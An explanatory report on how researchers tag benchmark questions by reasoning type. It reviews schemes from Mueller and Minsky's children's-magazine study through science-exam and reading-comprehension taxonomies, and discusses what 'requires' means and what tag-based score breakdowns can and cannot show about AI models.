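# Taxonomies of the Reasoning Types That Questions Require, and What They Show About AI Question Answering

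## What a reasoning-type taxonomy is and what it is used for

A reasoning-type taxonomy is a list of kinds of reasoning, such as recalling a fact, comparing, planning or doing arithmetic, that researchers use to describe the questions in a test. Annotators label each question with one or more of these types. Researchers can then count how many questions require planning, for example, and check whether an AI system does worse on them than on the rest.

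*Using Thought-Provoking Children's Questions to Drive Artificial Intelligence Research* (Mueller and Minsky, 2015) lists "Who is the tallest person you know?", a question from a children's magazine, under two types of reasoning, database retrieval and comparison. To answer it, you have to recall the people you know and roughly how tall they are, then work out who is tallest. A system that could recall heights but not compare them would get the question wrong, as would one that could compare heights but not recall them, and the wrong answers would look much the same. Tagging questions by reasoning type is an attempt to tell such failures apart by looking at how the system does on other questions that need only recall or only comparison.

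In this report, a scheme is the full list of types, with their definitions and the rules for applying them. A tag is one type assigned to one question, and an annotator is the person or program that assigns tags.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards* (Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues, 2020) describes reading tests in which each entry has a passage, a question and an expected answer. A common score is the percentage of a system's answers that exactly match the expected ones.

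A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to answer questions, producing text one piece at a time.

Some systems also use a search program to retrieve passages from a collection such as Wikipedia, and the model reads them before it answers. As a reasoning type, however, retrieval means finding a fact, whether in a passage or in memory, and doing little more with it.

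Reasoning-type taxonomies developed alongside question-answering tests. Mueller and Minsky wrote theirs in 2015 for the magazine questions. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko et al., 2018) replaced a rough earlier list for school science questions with written definitions and instructions. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022) counted over 80 new question-answering and reading datasets in two years. It found that nearly every paper introducing one sorted a small sample of its questions into its own categories, which varied too much to compare across papers. Language models now do much of the tagging.

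### Four things a scheme can describe

A scheme can describe a question's form, the form of its answer, and the knowledge and reasoning it requires. Mueller and Minsky kept these separate. By their definitions, the tallest-person question is open-ended because it comes without answer choices. It calls for one answer, a personal one that nobody else could look up. The knowledge probably falls under what they call relations, meaning facts that link people or things. The reasoning consists of retrieving and comparing that knowledge.

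People often confuse the reasoning a question requires with the format of its answer. Rogers and colleagues complain that researchers discuss "extractive" question answering, in which the system copies its answer out of a passage, as though it were one problem. It is only an answer format, and the questions that use it can differ greatly. Sorting questions by their first word has a similar flaw. About 22.5% of the questions across 60 datasets are "what" questions, but "what" can introduce a thing, a colour, a country or a day, and in any case the word describes the answer, not the process of reaching it.

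A scheme that sorts questions only by reasoning type can point developers to the wrong fault. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a case at the Chinese company Baidu, where the scheme also covered the information a question depends on, the task, the solving steps and the required form of the answer. When the researchers continued training a model, nearly every benchmark score improved, but the score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fell by 46.82%. This looked like damage to the model's reasoning. When they sorted the failures by answer form, they saw that the model often gave the correct answer and then kept on writing. The training code had been ignoring errors on the marker that ends a text, so the model was no longer learning when to stop. Fixing the code, without changing the training data, raised the score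 from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the extra training.

Knowledge and reasoning are the hardest pair to separate, because the reasoning a question takes depends on what the solver already has. Boratko and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another. If the solver finds a sentence saying that trees change solar energy into chemical energy, they only have to match it to the right option. If they instead find that plants do this, and separately that trees are plants, it becomes a multi-step question, one that requires combining two or more facts. For the same reason, Schlegel and colleagues give a question "retrieval" as its only reasoning tag when the passage states the answer outright, even if the question asks for a total that someone once had to add up.

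In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the difference between knowledge and reasoning as one of degree, which depends on how much the solver must transform information to reach the answer. Since most tasks involve both recall and transformation, they call a benchmark "knowledge-centric" or "reasoning-centric" according to which dominates.

### One tag, several tags, or tags in order

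If annotators may choose only one tag, they must label the tallest-person question as either retrieval or comparison. Many schemes work this way. The annotation instructions in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) call for the single type that best describes "the dominant inferential operation". In *Autodata* (2026), a language model proposed 98 categories for a set of machine-written questions, reduced them to 11, and then put each question into exactly one. Because every question counts once, the overall score is the average of the scores for the types, weighted by the number of questions in each. But a single tag doesn't record that a question combines several types of reasoning, and for many questions that combination is the whole difficulty.

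Mueller and Minsky allowed several reasoning tags per question, as did Schlegel and colleagues, so the groups overlap. Suppose a system fails every question tagged with both retrieval and comparison and passes everything else. Its scores for both types will drop, and someone reading the breakdown (the list of scores by type) could conclude that it is bad at retrieval and at comparison when it is only bad at combining them. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a model's mathematics failures, where several combinations of steps were worse than the sum of their pairwise effects predicted.

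Boratko and colleagues had annotators rank the tags they gave each question by importance. Because so many questions involve matching words or combining facts, annotators were to put any other type that applied ahead of these two. A question that requires a physics formula and some word matching is therefore tagged "algebraic, linguistic". Ranking keeps the combination and still gives each question one top tag for sorting, but annotators can disagree about the order as well as the tags.

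Some taxonomies mix these approaches. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives each valid question one of five skills and separately marks whether answering it required information from several sentences. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) replaces yes-or-no tags with written rubrics for rating how much of each ability a question demands. On such scales, the tallest-person question might score low on recall for a small child and much higher for a village doctor, because even the amount of an ability a question demands depends on who is answering.

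### What people use the schemes for

One use of a taxonomy is to find out what a test covers, since the test's name often doesn't make this clear. *BenchBrowser* (2026) notes that many benchmarks, including WinoGrande and BIG-bench, have no skill labels on individual questions, which makes it hard to see what they test. Li and colleagues built their scheme on samples from sixteen common benchmarks to profile each one. Such profiles can show that a benchmark mixes several quite different demands, or that two benchmarks with different names test much the same thing.

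In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue that test designers should first specify what a system needs to understand for some class of applications, then write questions to cover it. They say designers tend instead to pick question types they presume to be difficult. Under their approach, the list is a plan for the test, whereas most taxonomies classify questions that already exist.

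Taxonomies are also used to locate a model's failures. One wrong answer may come from an ambiguous question or an unlucky run, so Li and colleagues count something as a weakness only if the model fails consistently across questions with the same labels. An example is the group of questions that require gathering evidence from a whole passage and are scored by exact match.

The last use of a taxonomy is to decide what to build or train next. Li and colleagues found the combinations of solving steps on which their model did worst, such as tracking constraints while checking boundary cases, and chose extra training examples to match. They then tested the model on AIME, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, giving it 128 attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share solved rose from 6.67% to 26.67% on the 2025 problems and from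 zero to 26.67% on the 2026 problems. The competition has at most a few dozen problems a year, so the gain amounts to a handful of them. This is decent evidence that the tags helped to find useful training data, but it doesn't show whether the model now performs the steps that the tags name.

### Three meanings of "requires"

All of this assumes that a question requires a certain type of reasoning, and "requires" has at least three meanings. A question in HotpotQA, a multi-step reading test, shows how much they can differ. The solver must give the 2010 population of a city identified only as 2.1 miles southwest of a former radar station, Marietta Air Force Station. One passage places the station 2.1 miles northeast of Smyrna, Georgia. Another gives Smyrna's population at the 2010 census as 51,271. The solver also receives several other passages.

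The reasoning a question requires can mean what a competent person would do to answer it. That person would find the station, reverse the direction to get Smyrna, go to the passage on Smyrna and read off the figure. Boratko and colleagues used this meaning when they told annotators to consider what "a competent student with access to Wikipedia" would need. Specifying the imagined solver and the source keeps one annotator from tagging for a professor and another for a ten-year-old.

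The reasoning a question requires can also mean the least that is enough to get the answer. As Schlegel and colleagues point out, "2010" occurs in the question and in only one sentence of the passages, the one with the answer. Matching that word is a shortcut that gives the right answer without the reasoning the question was meant to call for. Sugawara and colleagues used this meaning when they annotated the minimum skills for choosing the correct answer, and so did Li and colleagues, who told annotators to mark only the steps on the "minimal sufficient solving path". But annotators can only write down the shortest path they notice, and a program may find a shorter one that no person would think of. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019) notes that it is difficult to determine precisely whether a question actually requires a type of reasoning,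 and limits its own reasoning skills to those that work on information explicit in the passage.

Finally, it can mean what a given system did when it answered. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that accuracy alone cannot show whether an answer came from reasoning, which they define as a search through intermediate steps, or from memorisation or simple association. To find out, researchers have to look at the process. Some look at the trace, the written reasoning that a model produces on the way to its answer. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), for example, labels stretches of the trace rather than the question.

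In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) compared how a competent person would answer a question with how models did. For a question about which of two films came out earlier, they expected a reader to interpret the question, find the two release dates and choose the earlier one. They then estimated which words the models had relied on, and swapped "earlier" for "later" to see whether the answer changed as it should. On comparison questions, larger models were more likely to rely on the right words, but even they struggled to generalize to new cases.

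The evidence about reasoning types divides along the same lines. Hand tagging and studies of annotator agreement concern what a competent person would do, as does tagging by a language model, which stands in for the person. Ablation tests, which remove the information that a type of reasoning would need and check whether systems still answer correctly, concern the least reasoning that suffices. Labels on traces concern what the system did, provided that the trace reflects how the model got its answer. Statistical models of scores also concern the systems, since they test whether questions with the same tag are hard for the same systems. Score breakdowns usually sort questions by what a person would do and then report how systems performed, so a low score for "comparison" means that a system is bad at comparing only if it attempted a comparison.

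### Why a required skill belongs to the whole dataset

Rogers and colleagues write that analysts of test questions generally assume that people and models would use the same skills on a given question, and they include their own list of skills in this criticism. But these models learn any pattern in their training data that happens to predict the right answer. Suppose a question requires working out whom "she" refers to, but also contains a word that, throughout the dataset, tends to appear when the first answer option is correct. A model can pick the first option and be right without resolving the pronoun.

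The shortcut can't be seen in the question itself because it comes from the other questions in the dataset. It may vanish if the dataset is divided differently into training and test portions. Another model may miss it, and a second training run of the same model may give a different result. Rogers and colleagues therefore conclude that whether a question "requires" a skill depends on the entire dataset as well as the question.

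One can fairly defend a tag as a claim about people, not machines, since anyone who reads the pronoun question properly still has to resolve the pronoun. The argument therefore doesn't affect the meaning based on what a competent person would do, but it seriously weakens the other two. People need those two meanings to conclude that a system can compare because it correctly answered a question that requires comparison.

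The argument was originally about models that learn from a benchmark's own training questions. Today's language models more often see only a few examples in the prompt, or none. Rogers and colleagues argue that the same limitation applies because these models still carry patterns from their training text, which is far harder to search for shortcuts. Nwadike and colleagues illustrate it with school mathematics problems. A model that has seen three problems of a certain style may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 of them it can solve the next one by routine. If the test problem itself was in the training text, the model may only need to remember it. An annotator would give the problem the same tag in all three cases.

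## The 2015 study of children's magazine questions

The questions that Mueller and Minsky tagged come from *Highlights*, an American magazine for children aged 6 to 12. According to the magazine, Garry Cleveland Myers and Caroline Clark Myers founded it in 1946 to develop children's thinking and reasoning as well as their reading. Its BrainPlay column consists of questions meant to make a child think, such as "Name three uses for bells."

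Erik Mueller, who had worked on IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, and Henry Minsky thought the column would make a good test for AI. Other tests of the time drew on school science or asked about a short story that contained the answer. The magazine's questions depend instead on what children pick up from everyday life, and many of the answers are things nobody has written down. In their proposed task, a system produces answers to a question, along with any general lessons it learned by working them out. Since 87% of the questions come without answer choices and many have no single right answer, they suggested that people judge the results.

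### How they tagged the questions

Mueller and Minsky took the column's questions from the 2000 issues. When an entry contained several questions in a row, they split it into subquestions and kept only the first. This gave them 244 questions, each short enough to tag as a unit. Dropping the follow-ups also removed some of the reasoning, because a question such as "Why?" can require quite different reasoning from the one before it.

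They started from an initial set of tags and revised it as they worked through the questions. There were about 65 tags in all, most of them for things other than reasoning. Revising the list this way is sensible, but it means that the list fits these 244 questions because it was adjusted to them. Only a test on new questions could show whether it would also fit those from another magazine, or from the same magazine in another year.

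Nine of the tags are reasoning types, which the table explains. Only the questions about the tallest person and the televisions come from the magazine; the others are illustrations.

| Reasoning type | What the solver does | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database retrieval | Looks up facts in memory | Who is the tallest person you know? | 92 |
| Simulation | Imagines a situation and follows what happens in it | What happens to a snowman when spring comes? | 60 |
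| Planning | Works out actions that lead to a goal | What might happen if televisions everywhere stopped working? | 55 |
| Comparison | Weighs two or more things against each other | Who is the tallest person you know? | 46 |
| Episodic memory | Recalls an event from their own life | What did you do on your last birthday? | 24 |
| Visualization | Pictures how something looks | Which capital letters look the same upside down? | 21 |
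| 3D simulation | Imagines objects moving or fitting together in space | Would your bed fit through the kitchen window? | 19 |
| Invention | Comes up with something new | Can you make up a game that uses a ball and a bucket? | 8 |
| Arithmetic | Calculates | How many legs do three dogs have? | 3 |

That makes 328 tags, or 1.34 per question. If every question received at least one tag, then at most 84 received a second and at least 160 received only one. So questions that combine types, like the one about the tallest person, are a minority in this collection, though a more generous annotator might have found more of them. For example, to name three uses for bells, a child has to recall where bells are found and perhaps also imagine what else a loud ringing object would be good for.

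More than a third of the column's questions call for retrieval and about a quarter for simulation, but very few call for arithmetic. A test made from this column could therefore give some evidence about recall but almost none about arithmetic, because one wrong answer would change the arithmetic score by 33 points.

Mueller and Minsky also checked the breadth of the questions against a standard textbook, *The Cognitive Neurosciences*, edited by Michael Gazzaniga and George Mangun. They matched their tags and other features of the task to six of the book's eleven parts: learning, sensation, movement, memory, language and social understanding. Two of the unmatched parts cover research methods and neuroscience in society, which no children's question would test. The other three cover development and evolution, visual attention, and consciousness. The match is loose, since the only entry for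 learning is that a system is supposed to learn from the questions, and database retrieval, the most common reasoning type, doesn't appear. Still, it is fair support for their claim that the questions "span many aspects of intelligence", if that means the abilities people would use to answer them.

### Doubtful tags

Episodic memory is on both of the study's lists, knowledge types and reasoning types, with a count of 24 on each. The term, popularized by the psychologist Endel Tulving, means memory of events a person has lived through. It is understandably on both lists, because remembering your last birthday is something you do and the birthday is also something you know. But if the same 24 questions carry both tags, a system would always get the same score on both, and nobody could tell whether it lacked the memories or couldn't search them.

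The boundary with retrieval is also hard to draw. Mueller and Minsky use the question about the tallest person you know as an example of database retrieval, yet it depends on your own life as much as a question about your last birthday does.

The television question is harder to classify. Mueller and Minsky give it as an example of planning, but most people would probably answer it by imagining a world without working televisions and following the consequences, such as families talking more, repair shops filling up, and sports fans going to the stadium. That sounds like simulation. The planning tag is defensible, though, because people who normally watch television in the evening would need something else to do, and their new plans are part of the answer. A second annotator could reasonably choose either tag, or both.

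This matters because simulation and planning are the second and third largest types, with 60 and 55 questions. Moving ten similar questions from planning to simulation would change those counts to 70 and 45. Simulation is also close to visualization and 3D simulation, and a question about whether a bed fits through a window could plausibly go under any of the three.

Mueller and Minsky report no agreement figure, so it is unclear how many of the 328 tags another careful reader would have assigned. The large differences in the counts would probably remain if some tags were different, since no plausible retagging would make arithmetic common, but the order of simulation and planning might change. Later schemes included written definitions meant to settle disputed cases in advance.

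### Do harder questions need different reasoning?

Mueller and Minsky wanted to know which kinds of question are harder. They used a question's position in the column as a stand-in for difficulty, treating later questions as harder, and calculated the correlation between each tag and position. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means that questions with the tag tended to come later.

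Among the reasoning types, planning had a correlation of +0.26, simulation +0.13, arithmetic +0.13 and database retrieval −0.14. The pattern looks sensible, with younger children recalling things and older ones planning and calculating. The other five types don't appear in the published list, where every correlation is at least 0.10 away from zero.

Most of this pattern is weaker than it looks. With 244 questions, a correlation has to be at least about 0.126 away from zero to pass the usual 5% test, and simulation (0.1269) and arithmetic (0.1263) barely pass. A tag with no real link to position would pass one time in twenty, so about three of the roughly 65 tags that Mueller and Minsky tried should have passed by chance.

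Thirteen tags passed the 5% threshold, which suggests that a question's position is related to what it is about, but it is hard to know which of the thirteen results to believe. The Bonferroni correction, a cautious remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tags tried, which raises the cutoff to about 0.21 in either direction. Four tags pass it: caring (+0.31), planning (+0.26), plans and goals (+0.23) and action (−0.22). Planning is the only reasoning type among them. The plans and goals tag probably applies to many of the same questions as planning, so those two results may be one.

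The arithmetic correlation is the least reliable because it is based on three questions. If one of the three had appeared in the middle of its column instead of near the end, the correlation would have dropped to about 0.08. Even the planning correlation of 0.26 is modest, since it means the tag accounts for about 7% of the variation in position.

Position is also an indirect measure of difficulty, because it reflects what the editors thought suited older children, not how many children answered well. There is also little reason to expect an AI system to find the same questions hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 18 models on short questions that most adults can answer, many of them about pictures. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People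 did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were easy for people but among the models' weakest areas. The comparison is rough, because the people answered a larger set of questions than the models did and the researchers wrote every question to make at least one model fail.

The magazine data contain a hint of the same reversal. Questions whose answer isn't text tend to come early in the column (−0.17), so they count as easy for children, but a program that only writes text can't answer them. Today's chatbots fluently discuss the later questions, which are about caring for others and making plans.

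### How the 2015 claim has aged

Mueller and Minsky did not test any AI system on their questions. They considered such questions far beyond the AI of 2015 and asked of systems that could not answer them, "how can we really say that they are intelligent?"

This is out of date as a statement about what AI can answer. According to *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), many of the reasoning tasks that researchers traditionally give to children are straightforward for the strongest models. It adds that some of them, including the Sally–Anne test, are discussed at length in books and online. In that test, a child predicts where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. A model may remember the answers to such widely discussed tasks.

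Early in 2026, models still made mistakes on everyday questions that contained a trap. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight models 100 such questions, for example whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. You have to drive, because the car has to get there. The best model was right 80.3% of the time, and the eight models averaged only 40% on questions like this one, where an object has to be present. In Mueller and Minsky's terms, this would be a failure of simulation, because anyone who imagines arriving at the agency on foot will notice that the car is missing.

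The newest models do much better on simple questions. In tests by Kelly and colleagues from November 2026, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Individual people scored 90.8% on the original versions, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three out of four people solved. Each question came with three close variants, and the same five models answered all four versions correctly on four tries each for only 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups. Misreading pictures caused about three-quarters of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and Mueller and Minsky's task has no pictures.

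None of these tests uses the magazine's own questions, and all of them have answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, unlike most of the magazine's questions. The nearest match to "Name three uses for bells" is the Alternative Uses Test, a standard creativity test that asks people to list unusual uses for an everyday object. According to *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026), models have in some cases reached or exceeded the average human score on it. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls the findings on such tasks contradictory, with people ahead in some experiments and machines in others, and attributes this to differences in method. Models can therefore answer such questions, and the disagreement is now about whether their answers are more original than people's.

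AI models' answers may also lack variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot. When they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, they reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. A class of children would presumably give more varied answers. But in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that the metaphors did not fall into two clusters. They also objected that the original study had judged similarity against answers to unrelated requests, since answers to the same question are bound to be more alike. Some of the effect remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

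Open-ended questions also make it harder to use the tags to identify a system's weaknesses. To say that a system is weak at planning, someone has to decide which of its answers to the planning questions are bad. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers to an open-ended request, and the judges often disagreed about which was better. If the human judges that Mueller and Minsky proposed also often disagreed, a low score for planning could reflect the judges' tastes as much as the quality of the system's plans.

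## Schemes for school science tests and reading passages

Mueller and Minsky fitted their tags to one set of magazine questions. Later researchers built schemes for much larger tests, mostly school science exams and reading passages with questions about them. They had to decide where to get the types from, how to define them, how many tags to allow per question, and what information to assume the solver starts with. The same question can be classified as comparison, synthesis or plain retrieval depending on these choices.

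### Types drawn from explanations

In 2013, Peter Clark and two colleagues sorted 50 fourth-grade science questions from New York into seven categories, such as definitions, causality and processes, with one category per question. Jansen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2016), in *What's in an Explanation?*, applied the same categories to 432 elementary exam questions from 14 states and found that one category was too few for more than a third of them, which needed at least two kinds of knowledge. Some categories were also too broad. "Processes" covered questions about a single stage, such as the role of a producer in a food chain, which one sentence may answer. It also covered whole sequences, such as the life cycle from egg to adult.

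So they wrote an explanation for each correct answer and tagged the explanation's sentences instead of the question. They took sentences from two study guides, a children's science dictionary, and a simplified online dictionary, and wrote any that were missing. One question asks what form of energy melts an ice cube. The explanation is that ice is a solid, melting is a change from solid to liquid, solids melt when heated, heating means adding heat, and heat is a kind of energy.

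Jansen and colleagues tagged these sentences with the relations they express, using 21 types in three groups. The retrieval types are simple links, such as "a plant is a kind of living thing". The types that support inference include actions, purposes and requirements, and the complex inference types include changes, causes, transfers and if–then conditions. Of the 212 questions they tagged, 83% had an explanation that included a "kind of" link, 45% had one that included a change, and 21% had one that included a cause.

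The advantage of this method is that a second reader can check each tag against a particular sentence. But the tags also depend on how much the explainer spelled out. Jansen and colleagues admit that many of the explanations look too wordy to a person, because they include background that an answer may not need and sentences that only link one term to another. Nearly half of the questions had more than ten tagged relations, far more than a child who already knows that heat melts ice would need. The researchers also set aside about 18% of the questions because they were hard to explain in words. Many of these were spatial or mathematical, which is probably why the 21 types include none for arithmetic or spatial reasoning.

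### From examples to written definitions

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) released the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC, a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions for pupils aged about 8 to 13. Its Challenge Set consists of the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched some 50 billion words of web text for a sentence resembling the question together with each answer option. The other measured how often the words of the question and of each option occur close together.

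The Challenge Set excludes a question about which property of air a barometer measures, because many web sentences mention barometers and air pressure together. It includes "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The answer is luster, but the search found no sentence saying so, and "mineral" often occurs near wrong options such as "hardness". The filter therefore directly checks that two shortcuts fail, at least on that collection of text: finding a sentence that states the answer, and picking the option that often occurs near the question's words. It can't rule out other shortcuts. Researchers still use the Challenge Set, for example in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026).

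Clark and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 of the hard questions into eight knowledge types and nine reasoning types, according to the main challenge in each question. They gave one example question per type and acknowledged that the sorting was subjective. A single example gives annotators little help with unclear cases.

Boratko and colleagues therefore wrote a rule for each type. They kept seven of the knowledge types (definitions, basic facts, causes and processes, purpose, algebra, experiments and physical models) and dropped "structure", which they thought too rare in ARC to need its own type. The table lists their nine reasoning types with shortened rules.

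| Reasoning type | When annotators should use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question logic | The question makes no sense without the answer options | Which of four items is not made from a natural material? |
| Linguistic matching | The solver has to match the question to the wording of a retrieved fact | Which option best describes a mineral? |
| Causal / explanation | One retrieved fact is enough to work out the answer | Why can steam cook food? |
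| Multi-step ("multihop") | The answer takes at least two separate facts | Which property of a mineral can you see? |
| Hypothetical / counterfactual | The solver has to apply general facts to a situation described in the question | What would life on Earth need if the Sun were larger? |
| Comparison | The question asks the solver to compare things in some respect | What does a red star have more of than the Sun? |
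| Algebraic | The answer takes any numerical calculation | What is a device's resistance, given its voltage and current? |
| Physical model | The answer depends on how things relate in space or affect each other physically | Where is a sidewalk hottest on a sunny day? |
| Analogy | The question states an analogy directly | Which body system works like the messenger molecules in a cell? |

The rules sort questions by several different features. Question logic concerns the form of the question. Explanation and multi-step differ in the number of facts required, and Boratko and colleagues suggest testing this by asking whether you would need one factual statement or at least two to explain the answer to a ten-year-old. Comparison and algebra describe what the solver does with the facts. One question can easily satisfy three of these rules without any labeling error. "Algebraic" and "physical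 model" are also knowledge types, defined almost the same way as the reasoning types, which repeats the problem with episodic memory in the magazine study.

Annotators gave each question an average of 1.7 reasoning tags, which they ranked. They had to rank linguistic matching and multi-step reasoning below any other type because the researchers wanted as many distinct groups as possible. As a result, the top tag is not always the most important one. For example, if the hard part of a physics question was finding the right formula in a text, annotators still had to put "algebraic" first. Even with written rules, they disagreed widely about the reasoning types.

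### How the tag depends on the fact retrieved

Some of that disagreement may arise because annotators imagined the solver finding different facts. The tag for the redwood question from Boratko and colleagues is linguistic matching if the solver finds the fact about trees, but multi-step if the solver finds only the same fact about plants and has to add that trees are plants.

The instructions were meant to keep annotators from imagining different sources. Annotators had to assume an ideal source of knowledge for the knowledge types and the competent student with Wikipedia for the reasoning types. But this student could probably find either version of the redwood fact, so the labelling program also showed search results from 14 million science sentences that Clark and colleagues had collected. Annotators could use these results to decide between linguistic matching and multi-step. They could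 also run their own searches, which often gave better results than the automatic ones. An annotator whose search went well might therefore tag the redwood question as linguistic matching, while one whose search went less well might tag it as multi-step.

Jansen and colleagues had described the same difficulty two years earlier. A solver with a large enough store of facts can answer many questions with one lookup, while a solver with a small store has to combine several facts. They therefore used only books written for the right school grade. This makes the tag more definite, but the tag then describes the reasoning that a pupil with those books would need. A language model's training text contains far more, very likely including sentences about redwoods and sunlight.

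### Reading tests: a ladder and a list of skills

In a reading test every solver gets the same passage, so there is less room for argument about the source. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) collected about 120,000 questions on CNN news articles in *NewsQA*. They showed the question writers only the headline and summary points of each article, so that they would ask things they were curious about instead of rewording sentences from the text. Other people then marked the answers in the full article.

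The researchers labeled the type of reasoning required by 1,000 questions from NewsQA and 1,000 from SQuAD, a similar collection based on Wikipedia. They adapted the types from an earlier analysis of news questions and ordered them from what they considered easiest to hardest.

| Type | What it means | NewsQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | Important words in the question also appear right around the answer | 32.7% | 39.8% |
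| Paraphrasing | One sentence expresses the question in other words | 27.0% | 34.3% |
| Inference | The reader has to fill in something the article leaves incomplete | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| Synthesis | The reader has to combine several sentences | 20.7% | 11.9% |
| Ambiguous or insufficient | The article has no answer, or more than one | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Ranking reasoning types by difficulty makes it easy to compare two datasets. Inference and synthesis together account for 33.9% of NewsQA and 20.5% of SQuAD. But the researchers assumed the order of difficulty without testing it, and the last type describes a fault in the question more than a kind of reasoning. When a question fitted two types, they chose the harder one. This raises the share of hard questions in both datasets, though the gap between them is probably real because the same rule applied to both.

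The ladder also mixes two meanings of "requires". Trischler and colleagues define word matching by what a keyword search program could answer, which concerns the minimum needed to answer a question, but they define inference and synthesis by what a reader has to do. Under the rule for questions that fit two types, a question that a keyword search could answer may still count as synthesis.

Saku Sugawara's group in Tokyo used a longer list, of ten skills, and let annotators choose as many as they liked. Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa, in *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*, took the idea from unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately. They illustrated the skills with a two-sentence story in which John's sister is named Sylvia and John was annoyed because his sister ate his cake. Answering why John was annoyed requires only one skill, understanding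 a causal relation. If the question uses "irritated" instead of "annoyed", the reader also needs commonsense reasoning to connect the two words. If the answer then names Sylvia instead of "his sister", the reader also needs coreference resolution to recognize that they are the same person. Rewording the question and answer thus raises the number of required skills from one to three, even though the story stays the same.

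"Commonsense reasoning" was too vague to be much use, so Sugawara, Kido and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension*, split it up with the help of research on how people read. Psychologists distinguish between connecting a sentence to something earlier in the text and connecting it to outside knowledge. The new list had 13 skills:

- tracking several objects at once, mathematical reasoning, logical reasoning and analogy
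- coreference resolution, and understanding causal relations and relations in space and time
- ellipsis (supplying words that the text leaves out), bridging (inference from grammar and word meanings, such as synonyms), elaboration (inference from general knowledge) and meta-knowledge (knowledge about the writer, the reader or the kind of text)
- understanding complex sentences and punctuation

Four annotators labeled 100 questions from each of six datasets. They saw the passage, question and answer together, picked out the sentences needed to answer the question, and then tagged the skills needed to understand them. The tags therefore don't cover finding the right sentences, as Sugawara and colleagues point out. In a long document, that may be most of the difficulty.

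They measured a question's difficulty by the number of skills it requires. By this measure, harder texts do not always have harder questions. SQuAD's passages read at about the level of a college student (grade 14.7 on a standard readability formula), yet its questions needed only 1.28 skills on average, and 27% needed none. MCTest's simple children's stories read at grade 3.6, but its questions needed 1.56 skills on average. The measure is crude, since understanding a dash counts for as much as a logical deduction. *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* uses a later version of the list, with 12 skills, in ablation tests.

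### When the passage states the answer

Schlegel and colleagues drew on both science-exam schemes, the one by Jansen and colleagues and the one by Boratko and colleagues, and added types for questions that require something like a database query. There are four of these:

- Bridge: the reader joins facts from different sentences through something they both mention. To say which show the host of an awards ceremony stars in, you first have to find out who the host was.
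- Constraint: the reader picks the item that meets a condition in the question, for example the one Australian singer-songwriter among the writers of a song.
- Comparison: the reader compares properties of several things, for example by finding which of a song's writers comes first in the alphabet.
- Intersection: the reader looks for what several things have in common, for example the prize that two novelists both won.

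The scheme also has arithmetic types (addition, subtraction, counting, ordering numbers and other calculations), linguistic types such as negation and conditionals, and types for time, space, causes and answering by elimination.

If the passage states the answer, the question counts only as retrieval, so the tag depends on both the question and the passage. "How many total points were scored in the game?" is retrieval if the passage gives a total of 51, and addition if it gives only a final score of 27–24. The two versions of the redwood question differ in the same way, but with a passage, annotators can see which facts the solver has.

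The rule also reverses some of the tags in other schemes. Sugawara and colleagues tag a causal relation only where the text has an explicit expression such as "why" or "because", whereas Schlegel and colleagues tag one only where the passage does not state the cause explicitly. The question about John and the cake therefore requires causal reasoning in Sugawara's scheme but only retrieval in Schlegel's. Boratko and colleagues list a question about the brightest star in our galaxy as comparison, even though most people would look up the answer. If a passage named the star, Schlegel and colleagues would tag the question as retrieval.

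Similar names can also have different meanings. "Bridging" in the list of 13 skills means inference from grammar or word meanings, while "bridge" in the scheme by Schlegel and colleagues means multi-step reasoning. Sugawara and colleagues found that 42% of SQuAD questions need bridging, but this doesn't make them multi-step questions, since readers needed an average of only 1.04 sentences from the passage to answer a SQuAD question.

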